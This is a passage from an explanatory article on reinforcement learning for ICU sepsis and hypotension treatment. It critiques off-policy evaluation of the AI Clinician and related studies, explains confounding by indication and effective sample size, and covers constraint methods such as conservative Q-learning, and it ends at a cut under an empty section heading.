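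The weights depend on estimates of how likely clinicians were to choose each treatment. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) shows that when these probabilities are badly calibrated, the estimated value of a policy can be very inaccurate even in a simple navigation task. Small errors multiply across decisions. If clinicians choose a treatment 80% of the time but the model puts this at 70%, each ratio is 14% too high, and after 18 decisions the weight is 11 times too large. This error would cancel out in the weighted average if it affected every patient equally, but not if it affected only the severely ill, whose clinicians' habits are the hardest to estimate.

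Komorowski and colleagues tested one source of this uncertainty by holding the AI policy fixed and estimating the clinicians' behavior from 500 different clusterings. The lower 95% bound for the policy was above the upper 95% bound for the clinicians in 66.4% of the clusterings. In the other third, the choice of clustering alone made the advantage uncertain.

### Eighteen decisions in a row

A patient has to match the policy at every decision to keep her full weight, and the chance of that shrinks quickly. Assume that every patient has 18 four-hour steps, that the policy always names one treatment, and that clinicians independently choose this treatment 80% of the time. The share of patients who match throughout is

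$$0.8^{18}\approx 0.018$$

Of the 17,898 patients in the 2017 sepsis cohort, about 322 would match. Each would have the same weight, so the effective sample size would also be 322. In a severe subgroup of 300 patients, about 5 would match. At 50% agreement, one patient in 262,144 would match throughout, so there would most likely be no matches in the whole cohort, and probably none among the 79,073 admissions in the second database.

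300 is a plausible size for a severe subgroup. The AI Clinician's 17,083 patients in MIMIC-III had an average first SOFA score of 7.2, with a standard deviation of 3.2. If the scores were normally distributed, only about 80 patients would have started above 15. The real number may well be higher, because severity scores tend to have a long upper tail and some patients get worse after admission.

An assumed 80% agreement between clinicians and the policy is also too high for the sickest patients. In Raghu's 2019 comparison, clinicians would have chosen the deep Q-network's recommendation about 19% of the time for high-severity patients.

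Komorowski and colleagues knew that a policy naming a single treatment would leave most patients with a weight of zero, so for the evaluation they gave the recommended treatment a probability of 99% and split the remaining 1% among the other 24 treatments. Every patient then has some weight, but this adds little information. In the example with 80% agreement, if the clinicians' other choices are spread evenly over the 24 alternatives, one disagreement makes a patient's weight about 25 times smaller. The effective sample size rises from 322 to about 460 in the whole cohort, and from 5 to about 8 in the severe subgroup. At 50% agreement, one disagreement makes the weight 99 times smaller, and one or two patients would usually dominate the estimate.

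More real patients match the policy than the calculation predicts, because some stay only a day and some need so little treatment that almost any policy would agree with their clinicians. The patients who match are therefore not typical. Gottesman and colleagues used the same number of states as the AI Clinician and tested their policy on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 had a weight above zero. They call this count the effective sample size, though the formula above would give the same number or a smaller one. These 25 patients stayed for an average of 3.7 time steps, compared with 13 for all patients.

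They also tried the policy most favorable to the method, which names the treatment clinicians give most often in each state. Even then, only 167 of the 3,855 patients matched, and their stays averaged 6 steps. No learned policy that names one treatment per state could be expected to do better. Three of the AI Clinician's five authors (Komorowski, Celi and Faisal) also co-wrote this analysis, which appeared five months before the article in *Nature Medicine*.

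### A value that implies almost no deaths

Komorowski and colleagues did not report an effective sample size in their article, but the values they did report give a clue to it. Gottesman and colleagues checked one of their own estimates by converting it into a mortality rate, and found that the estimate was higher than it would have been if every patient had survived a stay of average length. The same check can be applied to the values Komorowski and colleagues reported.

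With γ at 0.99, a patient who survives contributes 100 × 0.99¹⁷, or 84.3, if their record has 18 steps, and 87.8 if it has 14. In the second database, 16.4% of patients died in hospital, so if every record had 18 steps, the clinicians' policy should have a value of 0.843 × (83.6 − 16.4), or 56.6. The reported value was 56.9, so converting mortality to value this way seems to work.

The AI policy's reported value of 84.5 corresponds to a mortality of zero if records have 18 steps and just under 2% if they have 14. Better dosing of fluids and vasopressors is very unlikely to save nearly every patient with sepsis. The interquartile range, 84.3 to 87.7, has almost exactly the limits one would expect if survivors with 18 steps dominated the average in some estimates and survivors with 14 steps dominated it in others. A quarter of the estimates lay between 84.3 and 84.5, which would be odd if each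 averaged over thousands of patients, some of whom died, but natural if a few survivors had most of the weight.

The narrow range comes from bootstrapping, which draws new cohorts at random from the existing records (2,000 times here) and repeats the calculation on each. If the patients with large weights all survived, they survive in every new cohort too. If the records contain no severely ill patient whose treatment followed the policy and who died, bootstrapping cannot add one, so the narrow range does not show that the estimate is precise.

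### The policy of giving no drugs

In the first detailed public critique, *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Jeter, Josef and colleagues pointed out a strange result in the AI Clinician article. In most of its 500 models, a policy of never giving either drug had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' policy. Jeter and colleagues argued that importance sampling ignores the hard cases, because when a very sick patient dies despite good treatment, her death counts against the clinicians but hardly counts against a policy that would have treated her differently.

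In theory, importance sampling corrects for this. Suppose that in the earlier example of a hospital with 900 mild and 100 severe patients, clinicians now withhold the vasopressor from all the mild patients and 2% of the severe ones. If no one received the drug, 5% of the mild patients and 60% of the severe ones would die, or 10.5% overall. Importance sampling gives each mild patient a weight of 1 and each untreated severe patient a weight of 50, so the two untreated severe patients represent all 100.

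But the estimate then depends on those two people. If both survive, the estimated mortality is 4.5%. If one dies it is 9.5%, and if both die it is 14.5%. There is also a 13% chance that no severe patient went untreated, in which case the estimate is 5% and comes entirely from mild cases. This worst case has the highest effective sample size, 900, compared with about 170 when there are two untreated severe patients. The overall effective sample size can therefore be high because the calculation includes no severely ill patients.

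Gottesman and colleagues had seen the same thing in their own data, where never treating seemed to outperform every other policy under one weighted method. Their learned policy looked better under a second method, which adds a model of patients' outcomes to reduce random error. They cautioned that if the model overestimates how well patients would do, this method's results will be too high as well.

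In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied to Jeter and colleagues point by point. They agreed that the score for never treating comes only from the healthiest patients, but denied that this was also true of the AI policy's score. If it were, they argued, the policy would mostly recommend no drugs, whereas it recommends more vasopressor than clinicians give. They added that clinicians' behavior is closer to never treating than the AI policy is, yet has the lowest value of the three.

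Neither argument answers the objection. A policy can recommend vasopressors in 30% of windows and still agree with clinicians from beginning to end mainly in patients who needed no vasopressors. The clinicians' value is low because it is the average outcome of all patients, each with a weight of 1, so no selection can raise it. Answering the objection would require showing how sick the patients with the largest weights were.

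The AI Clinician's policies were learned by policy iteration, which doesn't use importance sampling. The researchers used importance sampling only to choose among the 500 finished policies, so at most it could have influenced which one they kept. Jeter and colleagues therefore overreached when they suggested that importance sampling had taught the AI Clinician to avoid treating very sick patients so that their deaths wouldn't count against it.

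As evidence that the policy stays close to practice, Komorowski and colleagues reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. This shows that the exclusion rule had some effect, but in the other 237 states, nearly a third, 5% or fewer had received it. The count doesn't show whether the sickest patients are concentrated in those states. Far fewer records support a course of treatment than support a single decision. If 5% of clinicians agree with the policy at each step, one patient in 400 receives the recommended treatment for two steps in a row, and one in 8,000 for three.

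They also simulated 2.5 million patient histories with their model and got a mortality of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the records. But the simulated patients received the clinicians' treatments, for which data are plentiful, so the close match is weak evidence of what would happen under the AI policy's rarer choices.

The reply was stronger on the attempted reproduction. Jeter and colleagues had trained their own version on 5,366 patients, all of whom received both drugs, and showed one patient whose blood pressure stayed low for hours while their policy recommended nothing. Komorowski and colleagues objected that one patient's chart from a different model, trained on different patients, is not evidence about the AI Clinician. They also noted that leaving out untreated patients removes one of the hardest decisions, when to start treatment.

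Jeter and colleagues used one-hour windows because a vasopressor acts almost immediately, and a four-hour average can hide both a collapse in blood pressure and the treatment that reversed it. This is a good clinical reason, but shorter windows make evaluation harder because a 72-hour record then contains 72 decisions instead of 18. To keep the 322 matching patients from the example above, clinicians would have to agree with the policy on 94.6% of hourly decisions, instead of 80% of four-hour decisions.

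The two sides disagreed less about the policy's readiness than their tone suggests. Komorowski and colleagues described the AI Clinician as a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients, and accepted that it might have learned some wrong decisions. Komorowski's doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning Approaches to Optimise the Management of Patients with Sepsis* (2019), added a test on a British database and identified possible sources of inappropriate behavior. Later studies checked the policy against known hazards and showed clinicians its advice.

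### What figures for each SOFA band would add

Even without these doubts about the AI Clinician, a good average value is almost no evidence of how well a policy works for severe patients, because there are too few of them to affect the average much. The example below returns to the cohort of 17,898 patients with 80% agreement at each of 18 steps, and groups them by their first SOFA score because later scores partly reflect treatment. The mortality rates are made up, and the intervals assume no confounding.

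| First SOFA score | Patients | Effective sample size | Mortality under clinicians | Estimated mortality under policy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 7,000 | 126 | 5% | 4% | 2–9% |
| 5 to 15 | 10,598 | 191 | 15% | 12% | 8–17% |
| Over 15 | 300 | 5 | 50% | 40% | 12–77% |
| All | 17,898 | 322 | 12% | 9% | 7–13% |

Judging by the bottom row alone, the policy may be somewhat better than the clinicians. For the sickest patients, however, the data are compatible with the policy saving most of those who now die, and also with it killing many who now live. If the policy raised mortality among these 300 patients from 50% to 80%, it would cause 90 extra deaths. Mortality in the whole cohort would rise by only half a percentage point, which an estimate with an interval of 7–13% could not detect.

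The value for each band shows where the claimed benefit comes from, and the interval shows whether the data rule out serious harm. The effective sample size shows whether the interval is reliable, since a calculation on five patients who all survived can produce a very narrow one. If no severe patient's treatment matched the policy, the accurate entry in that row is "no estimate".

### Evaluation practice since the AI Clinician

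Three months after the article appeared online, *Nature Medicine* published advice on how to read such studies, *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019). Komorowski, Faisal and Celi were again among the authors. The guidelines recommend asking whether the algorithm had access to everything that influenced clinicians' decisions, how many patients the evaluation depended on, and whether the policy would behave as intended in future patients. For the second question, they cite the test above, in which only a few dozen of 3,855 patients counted. They conclude that learning from records will be most reliable for refining existing practice, because a policy close to what clinicians already do has a larger effective sample size.

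This is good advice, but where clinicians treat nearly all of the sickest patients alike, a policy that follows it can improve little on what the clinicians already do.

Five years later, there was still no common standard. According to *Position*, some studies used weighted importance sampling, some combined weights with a model of outcomes, and others used only the model. Many left out simple comparisons. The 2024 paper recommends comparing learned policies with ones that choose at random, never treat or always give the maximum dose, and with a model that imitates clinicians. If an obviously bad policy scores better than the clinicians, as never treating did in 2018, the evaluation method is probably at fault. The paper's experiments also cover 12 subsets of patients, defined by outcome or by risk. Dividing patients by risk is more useful to a clinician, who knows roughly how sick a patient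 is but not whether she will survive.

Evaluation practice in 2025 and 2026 remains uneven. The 2026 sedation study described earlier still related mortality to agreement with the policy. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), which examined policies for preventing blood clots after stroke, reported the effective sample size. In one analysis it was 93.6 out of 44,894 patients, or 0.21%, and the largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. A commonly recommended minimum is 10%, which is 48 times higher, so the study does not treat the weighted estimate as reliable.

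The stroke researchers then capped the weights at 10 and combined them with a model of outcomes. They checked whether this estimate came within 0.02 of one from a model alone. With the original reward, the difference was 0.055, so the check failed. With a reward adjusted for confounding, the difference was 0.007, so it passed. Passing is better than failing, but capping the weights makes the combined estimate depend more on its model, so the two estimates can agree and still share the same error.

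A minimum of 10% is also easy to misread, because precision depends on the number of patients, not the percentage. Ten percent of 44,894 patients is almost 4,500, but in a severe subgroup of 300 it is 30. If true mortality is 50%, a mortality estimate from 30 patients has a standard error of 9 percentage points.

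## Marking recommendations that the records hardly support, and holding a policy close to clinicians

A policy's average value gives a clinician little help in judging one recommendation for one patient. Some researchers therefore mark the recommendations that depend on few records. Others change how the policy is learned so that it stays close to treatments clinicians have given. Both approaches reduce the harm from sparse data, but neither can detect confounding by indication.

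### A range of doses instead of a single one

The system in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, developed at Johns Hopkins University, gives clinicians several options. For each four-hour window, it marks each dose as unobserved if no patient in the same state received it, rejected if its Q-value is significantly below the highest one, and accepted otherwise.

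The researchers used 21,189 ICU stays from MIMIC-III, sorted the time windows into 200 states and defined 30 treatments (five levels of fluid combined with six of vasopressor). This makes 6,000 Q-values, few enough to learn in minutes, so they could bootstrap the whole procedure, relearning every Q-value from each of 100 resampled sets of patients. A deep network takes so long to train that researchers sometimes repeat the training only five times. The spread of a Q-value over the 100 refits shows how much it depends on which patients happened to be in the records. In one state, for example, 500 to 960 mL of fluid without a vasopressor had the highest value, and the system also accepted every treatment whose value was not significantly lower.

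The system rejected 69.9% of the treatments that clinicians had given, with a stated confidence of 99%. To compare two treatments, the researchers applied a rank test to 100 refitted values for each. The stated confidence is misleading because this test becomes more sensitive with every additional refit, although refitting adds no patients. With 100 refits and a correction for 30 comparisons, the test can reject a treatment whose value is higher than the recommended treatment's in 36% of random pairs of refits. With 1,000 refits, it could reject one whose value is higher in 46% of pairs, which is nearly a tie. Clinicians would learn more from seeing the percentage of pairs in which a treatment's value is higher than from the word "rejected".

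The "unobserved" mark is more reliable because it is a simple count, but it does not distinguish a treatment that three patients received from one that 300 received. The bootstrap spread is meant to do that and usually does, but the Johns Hopkins researchers point out that the spread is also small when the outcomes are alike, for example when all three patients recovered. The number of patients behind each Q-value should therefore appear next to its range.

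### The bias against aggressive treatment

The Johns Hopkins researchers also found that learned policies tend to recommend too little treatment, and they traced this partly to how patients are grouped into states. If a state contains both patients in septic shock and patients who are much less ill, confounding by indication makes a low dose look better for all of them.

Unlike in the earlier example of 2,000 patients who shared one recorded state, the database here contains the information that separates the moderately ill from the gravely ill, but grouping patients into states discards it. The usual clustering method gives every standardized measurement equal weight, so two patients can land in the same state because their potassium, sodium and glucose are similar, even if their blood pressures differ.

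Better grouping can correct this part of the bias. The researchers used canonical correlation analysis, a form of subspace learning, which means replacing many measurements with a few informative combinations of them. The method looks for weights *u* and *v* that solve

$$\max_{u,v}\ \operatorname{corr}(Xu,\,Yv)$$

Each row of *X* holds one patient's measurements in one window and her treatment over the previous 12 hours. The same row of *Y* holds the treatment her clinicians chose next, whether she had sepsis or septic shock, and whether she eventually died. A measurement gets a large weight in *u* if it helps predict what is in *Y*. The method finds the best pair of weights, then looks for another pair that captures something new. The researchers kept five combinations and clustered patients on those instead of on the raw measurements.

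With the new states, patients with and without septic shock shared a state less often. When they still did, clinicians had given the two groups more similar doses of vasopressor, which suggests that the new states include more of the information clinicians use to make decisions.

The correction can also leave a policy less to learn from, because policies learn by comparing patients in the same state who received different treatments. If everyone in a state received a similar dose, there is less confounding but also less to compare. If the states captured clinicians' reasoning perfectly, the only remaining differences in treatment would come from habit or chance, and for the sickest patients there may be almost none.

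Some bias probably remained as well. Even with the new states, the policy recommended the highest vasopressor doses less often than clinicians gave them. The model also assigned clinicians' care about the same value as a policy of giving no vasopressors and at most 100 mL of fluid every four hours. As with the AI Clinician, this result casts more doubt on the Q-values than on the clinicians. Grouping patients better cannot account for information that was never recorded, and the researchers acknowledge that bootstrapping does not detect biases in the dataset.

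### How far away the most similar patients are

A patient who resembles nobody in the records is still assigned to a state, and the Q-values there may have a small spread that makes them look reliable. Measuring her distance from the most similar recorded patients can reveal how poorly the records represent her. Peng, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used this distance to help choose between two policies, a design known as a mixture of experts.

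They compressed each patient's history into 128 numbers and found the 300 closest time windows in the records of 15,415 patients. One of their policies, the kernel policy, copies the treatments given to those neighbors who survived. The other is a deep Q-network, which may recommend only treatments that clinicians gave in at least 1% of the neighboring windows. A formula then sets the probability of using the kernel policy:

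$$p_k=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

Here *x* contains nine facts about the patient, including her age, her SOFA score and the greatest distance to any of her neighbors. The weights *w* and the constant *b* are the ones that gave the combined policy the highest estimated value.

One percent of 300 windows is three, fewer than the five observations the AI Clinician's developers required. The rule also checks only how common a treatment is among the neighbors. Every patient has 300 nearest neighbors, however different they are from the patient, so a treatment can pass the test for an extremely ill patient because clinicians often gave it to much less ill patients.

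The distance is meant to identify such cases. But when it is large, the design can only shift the choice toward the deep Q-network, which was trained on the same records and so had no closer patients to learn from. The Johns Hopkins researchers expect deep networks to do poorly on such outliers too. A large distance is a better reason to give no recommendation than to switch policies.

Copying survivors, as the kernel policy does, can reintroduce the bias against treatment. Suppose 200 of the 300 neighbors got no vasopressor and 180 of them survived, while 100 got the drug and 60 of them survived. Clinicians withheld the drug from 67% of these patients, but 75% of the survivors went without it, so the policy withholds it more often than clinicians did. If the treated patients were already sicker, this shift has nothing to do with the drug's effect. Peng and colleagues suspected such a bias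 in their results, where the kernel policy recommended no treatment about twice as often as clinicians did and very rarely recommended a vasopressor.

By contrast, their deep Q-network recommended the highest level of both drugs about 3.8 times as often as clinicians gave it, so the 1% rule did not keep the network close to normal practice. The combined policy agreed with the kernel policy 87% of the time and with the network 26% of the time.

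### Retraining with a different seed, time window or reward

Researchers can also check whether a recommendation stays the same after changes that should not matter medically. Lu and colleagues, whose network undertreated severe patients and overtreated mild ones, tested this by varying one part of their set-up at a time. LSTM and GRU in the table are two standard designs for the part of the network that summarizes a patient's history.

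| Set-up | Clinicians gave a vasopressor | Network recommended one |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour windows, LSTM | 16% | 60% |
| The same, with different random seeds | 16% | 52–73% |
| One-hour windows, GRU | 16% | 77% |
| Four-hour windows, LSTM | 26% | 71% |
| Four-hour windows, GRU | 26% | 83% |

There are medical reasons to choose a shorter or longer time window, but none to choose one random seed over another or a GRU over an LSTM. Yet changing the seed alone shifted the recommendations by up to 21 percentage points, and off-policy evaluation could not show which version to use.

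The recommendations also depended on the reward. Lu and colleagues normally rewarded a fall in the predicted risk of death, and the network then recommended the highest level of fluid in 13% of time steps. With one of their rewards for long-term survival and organ function, this rose to 40%. Long-term rewards also made the recommendations depend more on the random seed, which is a drawback because patients care about long-term survival.

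In the Johns Hopkins system, adding a reward for a falling risk of death reduced the average recommended fluid from 485 to 419 mL per window. It also reduced the share of clinicians' treatments classed as suboptimal from 69.9% to 64.0%. Changing the definition of success therefore moved a net total of nearly 6% of clinicians' decisions from suboptimal to acceptable.

Lu and colleagues suggest looking for situations where many versions of a policy agree, then having clinicians and epidemiologists examine those recommendations separately. This seems a better use of the method than choosing the version with the highest estimated value. But they also point out that a policy that stays the same across all the versions can still be wrong for the reasons that affect any observational study, such as unrecorded differences between patients.

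### Models that agree and are all wrong

In the earlier example of confounding, a high dose that raised everyone's chance of survival appeared to lower it by 19 percentage points, about nine times the standard error of that difference. If researchers drew 100 bootstrap samples from these records and trained a model on each, all 100 models would almost certainly recommend the low dose. Their agreement would show that the association is not due to chance, but not that the low dose saves lives.

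Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control*, give a real example of agreement that is hard to interpret. They trained an ensemble of networks, each on a different random draw of patients, to choose among nine treatments every hour. As intended, the networks became less certain of their value estimates when a typical patient who died began to deteriorate, probably because such states are uncommon and patients deteriorate for many different reasons.

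The networks nevertheless consistently recommended a vasopressor for patients close to death. Clinicians had given these patients one only about 40% of the time, and much less often in the last ten hours. The results stayed similar when the researchers changed the learning algorithm and the way they sampled the records, and when they recommended the drug only if a set percentage of the networks did.

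But the records did not show when families and doctors had decided to stop life-prolonging treatment. A patient in the last hours of life may be receiving no vasopressor because of such a decision, and then dies whether or not the drug could have helped. Every network in the ensemble learned from records with this gap. The networks also predicted a higher risk of death without treatment. Nanayakkara and colleagues took this as a sign that even one untreated hour could be fatal, but withdrawal of care could produce the same prediction. The researchers caution that the disagreement does not mean doctors were systematically making poor decisions.

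This bias makes treatment look better than it is, the opposite of the bias in the Johns Hopkins study. Both biases can affect very sick patients in the same database, so raising every recommended dose for these patients would not be a safe correction.

### The penalty in conservative Q-learning

All of these warnings leave the Q-values as they are. Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar, Zhou, Tucker and Levine introduced in 2020, instead lowers the Q-values of treatments that the records rarely contain. A common version finds the Q-values that minimize

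$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_{a}e^{Q(s,a)}-\sum_{a}\hat\pi_b(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big]$$

The averages run over the records. The first part is the penalty, and α sets its strength. The logarithm is close to the highest Q-value in the state, so minimizing it lowers the Q-value of whichever treatment looks best. The subtracted sum raises the Q-values of treatments in proportion to π̂_b, the probability that clinicians gave them. The second part is ordinary Q-learning, in which the squared error pulls each Q-value toward *y*, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

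If every state has its own separate Q-values, setting the derivative to zero gives a simple result for any treatment in the records:

$$Q(s,a)=\bar y(s,a)-\alpha\left(\frac{p(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_b(a\mid s)}-1\right),\qquad p(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}}$$

Here *ȳ* is the average of *y* for that treatment. The treatment loses value if *p*, which is high for treatments that look good, exceeds how often clinicians chose it.

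Suppose 100 patients are in the same severe state and there is a single treatment decision, scored 1 if the patient survives and 0 if the patient dies. Clinicians gave 98 patients a vasopressor, and 49 of them survived. The other 2 got none, and both survived. Ordinary Q-learning gives the drug a value of 0.50 and withholding it a value of 1.00, so the policy withholds it on the evidence of two patients who may have survived by luck. With α at 0.1, the drug's value rises to 0.53 and the value of withholding it falls to −0.36, so the policy recommends the vasopressor.

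The penalty still allows departures from common practice when the records support them better. Suppose 40 of the 100 patients got no vasopressor and 70% of them survived, compared with 50% of those who got the drug. With the same α, withholding the drug has a value of 0.67 and giving it has a value of 0.52, so the policy withholds it. This is an improvement if the two groups were equally ill. But if the 40 untreated patients were less ill in ways the records don't show, withholding the drug may be a mistake, and the penalty doesn't prevent it.

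The formula also has a weakness that matters for the sickest patients. It depends on the share of patients who got a treatment, not on their number. Suppose a rare state has only four patients, and the two given one treatment survive while the two given another die. The penalty lowers the value of the better-looking treatment only from 1.00 to 0.96, because half of the patients received it. Conservative Q-learning therefore penalizes a rarely used treatment in a common condition, but it can still assign a high value to a treatment often used in a rare condition, even when few patients have received it. A neural network shares information between states, so it will not follow this arithmetic exactly, but the penalty still does not account for the number of patients.

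### Forcing doses toward those clinicians gave

Huang, Cao and Rahmani (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning For Sepsis Treatment: A Continuous Action Space Solution*, wanted a policy that names an exact dose, because dose levels can be too broad to use. In their data, the highest vasopressor level ran from 0.45 to 189 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Their basic method, however, still recommended small doses for critically ill patients. They therefore added a penalty for departing from clinicians, so that the policy network μ maximizes

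$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\,Q(s,\mu(s))-\lambda\,\big(a-\mu(s)\big)^2\right]$$

The dose *a* is the dose clinicians gave one step before the one the policy is choosing. This timing was chosen to discourage abrupt changes, which can be dangerous with vasopressors, and to keep the policy from simply imitating the clinicians' next decision.

With the penalty, recommended doses of both drugs rose with the SOFA score, much as clinicians' doses did. This makes the policy safer than one that gives almost nothing to patients in shock, but it is weak evidence that the policy has learned how to treat them. Suppose confounding makes the Q-value fall by *g* for each extra unit of the drug. The best dose under the formula is then

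$$\mu=a-\frac{g}{2\lambda}$$

The policy recommends the clinicians' dose minus a fixed amount. A stronger penalty for departing from the clinicians' dose makes that amount smaller, but the recommended dose is still too low.

Huang, Cao and Rahmani's policy recommended large vasopressor doses less often than clinicians gave them. But when they used the learned Q-values to compare policies, giving no drugs to any patient scored slightly better than both their policy and the clinicians' treatment. They attribute this to extrapolation error. The penalty had made the recommendations look sensible without correcting the Q-values behind them.

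### Keeping patients within familiar conditions

A treatment can be common for a patient's present condition and still lead to a condition that the records hardly cover. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, criticize conservative Q-learning for ignoring this. Their method adds a "guardian", a classifier that draws a boundary around the combinations of condition and treatment found in the records. A learned model of patients then predicts where each policy would lead, and the method solves

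$$\max_{\pi}\ V_r^{\pi}\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_{g}^{\pi}\le \bar c_{g},\quad V_{c_j}^{\pi}\le\bar c_j$$

*V_r* is the expected total reward, which is higher when SOFA scores are lower. *V_g* is the expected number of steps outside the boundary, with later steps counting less. The remaining safety limits penalize policies that let oxygen saturation fall below 92% or urine output below 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour.

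Yan and colleagues tested the method on 18,923 ICU stays from MIMIC-III. The guardian was clearly necessary for policies learned from the patient model. Without it, the same algorithm almost never agreed with clinicians. By the study's measure, its fluid doses also changed about 76 times as much from step to step as clinicians' did. The table shows the policies for which they could estimate mortality, leaving out two variants of conservative Q-learning.

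| Policy | Agreement with clinicians | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning with guardian | 0.91 | 5.5% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 0.79 | 4.9% |
| Patient model with guardian, no safety limits | 0.57 | 2.3% |
| Patient model with guardian and safety limits | 0.55 | 1.4% |
| Clinicians | – | 6.3% |

The last of the learned policies produced the headline result, an estimated 78% reduction in mortality compared with clinicians. No patient was treated under this policy. The mortality figure for clinicians is also hard to reconcile with the records, since 13% of patients died in the similar MIMIC-III cohort that Raghu and colleagues used.

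The estimated benefit also grows as agreement with clinicians falls. Departing from clinicians' decisions may save lives, or the estimates may become more optimistic the further a policy moves from well-recorded practice. The table can't distinguish between these explanations. Adding the guardian to conservative Q-learning made the policy more cautious and raised its agreement with clinicians, but worsened its estimated mortality.

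Yan and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a policy meeting the limit will probably keep patients inside the familiar region. But the limit applies to an average over all patients, so a policy could meet it while giving unsupported advice to every one of the sickest. For example, if the sickest 1% spent all 18 of their time steps outside the region and everyone else stayed inside, the average would be 0.18 steps per patient (ignoring the discount), which is within a limit of 0.2.

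The theoretical version of the guardian draws the smallest region that contains a chosen share of the records, say 95%. The 5% it leaves out will tend to be unusual cases, which could include most patients with very high SOFA scores. Such a patient is outside the region on arrival, whatever treatment she gets. Separate limits for each severity regime could at least show whether any policy meets the limit for the sickest group.

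### A test in simulated patients

Simulated patients let researchers see what happens when a learned policy makes every decision. In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which each simulated sepsis patient combines equations from physiology with a neural network fitted to one real patient's records. For the offline test, they trained policies on data from 100 simulated patients and evaluated them on 10 others. The training data came from policies that had learned by trial and error on each patient's own simulator.

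The policies that generated the data brought the average SOFA score of the 10 test patients to 5.2 after 96 hours. A single deep Q-network trained on the pooled data left the average at 9.3 and kept lactate in the safe range 79% of the time. Conservative Q-learning with a guardian did much better, at 7.1 and 90%, but still worse than the policies it had learned from. When the researchers trained this guarded method on data from the test patient's own simulator, the average score was 5.8.

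The data-generating policies were a hard standard to beat because they had been trained on the same patients they treated, which is impossible for clinicians. In a separate test on 70 simulated patients, even a single policy that had learned by trial and error ended at 7.3, so part of the gap comes from using one policy for every patient rather than from offline learning. The benchmark gives reasonable evidence that constraints prevent serious errors, but it leaves open whether a constrained policy can do better than ordinary clinicians.

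The simulators have the same gaps as the records. If a patient received a vasopressor throughout her stay, her record contains no direct evidence of what would have happened without it, so her simulator relies on its equations and on extrapolation. Ten test patients are also too few to show how the methods perform at SOFA scores over 15.

### What the constraints cost

Every constraint has a setting for its strength, and researchers have no good way to choose it from the records. In the example with two untreated survivors, conservative Q-learning recommends withholding the vasopressor when α is below about 0.02 and giving it when α is higher, even though the patient and the drug are the same. Researchers could choose the setting whose policy has the best estimated value, but off-policy evaluation is least reliable for the rare treatments that the setting controls.

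Nanayakkara and colleagues let clinicians set the balance between the learned values and normal practice. Their system scores each treatment by combining its estimated value with the probability that clinicians would give it, and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. This is more open than a fixed setting, because a clinician can adjust the balance and see whether the recommendation changes. But she has no better basis than the researchers for knowing how far to trust the learned values.

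A strong constraint also preserves whatever clinicians were doing when the records were made. MIMIC-III ends in 2012, and Huang, Cao and Rahmani list the age of their data as a limitation because sepsis guidelines keep changing. If clinicians of that period routinely gave too much fluid, a policy that must stay close to them will also recommend too much, even though its close agreement with the records would make it look safe.

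If 98% of patients in some condition got a vasopressor, a policy constrained to stay close to clinicians will recommend one. That is probably right, but the clinician learns nothing new from it. If the records contain only four such patients, what clinicians usually do is uncertain, and the policy is copying four individual decisions. A policy can add the most where hundreds of similar patients were treated in different ways, and where the choice depended more on the habits of the doctor or the unit than on how ill the patient was. Such decisions are likely to be more common at moderate severity than among patients with a SOFA score over 15.

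## Treating low blood pressure: clinicians review the disagreements group by group

In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) built a policy for treating hypotension, or low blood pressure. It gives advice only where clinicians had treated many similar patients in different ways. The researchers reduced more than 100,000 hourly records to 19 groups of similar situations, few enough for clinicians to examine one by one. The advice looked reasonable for patients whose pressure was only slightly low. For those with the lowest pressure, two of the policy's three versions recommended no treatment.

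### How the researchers found 19 decision regions

Zhang and colleagues studied 15,653 MIMIC-III ICU stays in which mean arterial pressure fell below 65 mm Hg at least three times. They followed each patient hour by hour for up to 72 hours and classified treatment as none, fluids, a vasopressor, or both, ignoring doses. The 11,739 stays used for training contained 102,844 hours with a pressure below 65.

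To decide which patients were similar, they trained a model to predict what clinicians would do and let it learn how much each measurement should count. The similarity of two patients *x* and *x′* is

$$k(x,x')=\exp\left(-\lVert w\odot x-w\odot x'\rVert^2\right)$$

where *w* holds the learned weights and ⊙ multiplies each measurement by its own weight. A measurement that hardly affects clinicians' decisions gets a small weight, so two patients can differ in it and still count as similar. Two patients are neighbors if their similarity is at least 0.95.

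An hour is a decision point if at least two of the four treatments were each used in 20 or more neighbors. The researchers then put all decision points into one cluster and repeatedly split any cluster in which patients who received different treatments differed, on average, by more than one standard deviation in any measurement. This reduces confounding by indication, but the limit is loose and would allow an average difference of about 3 SOFA points among the AI Clinician's patients.

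The clusters that remained are the decision regions, groups of similar patients in which clinicians' treatments vary. In each of the 19 regions, clinicians had given each of several treatments to more than 10 patients. An earlier version of the work, *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* (2021), looked for patients whose treatment a model could not predict even though the data included enough similar patients. Clinicians' decisions can be unpredictable because more than one treatment is acceptable, or because the clinicians saw something that the database lacks. The region allows a fair comparison of treatments only in the first case.

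### A policy with 19 states

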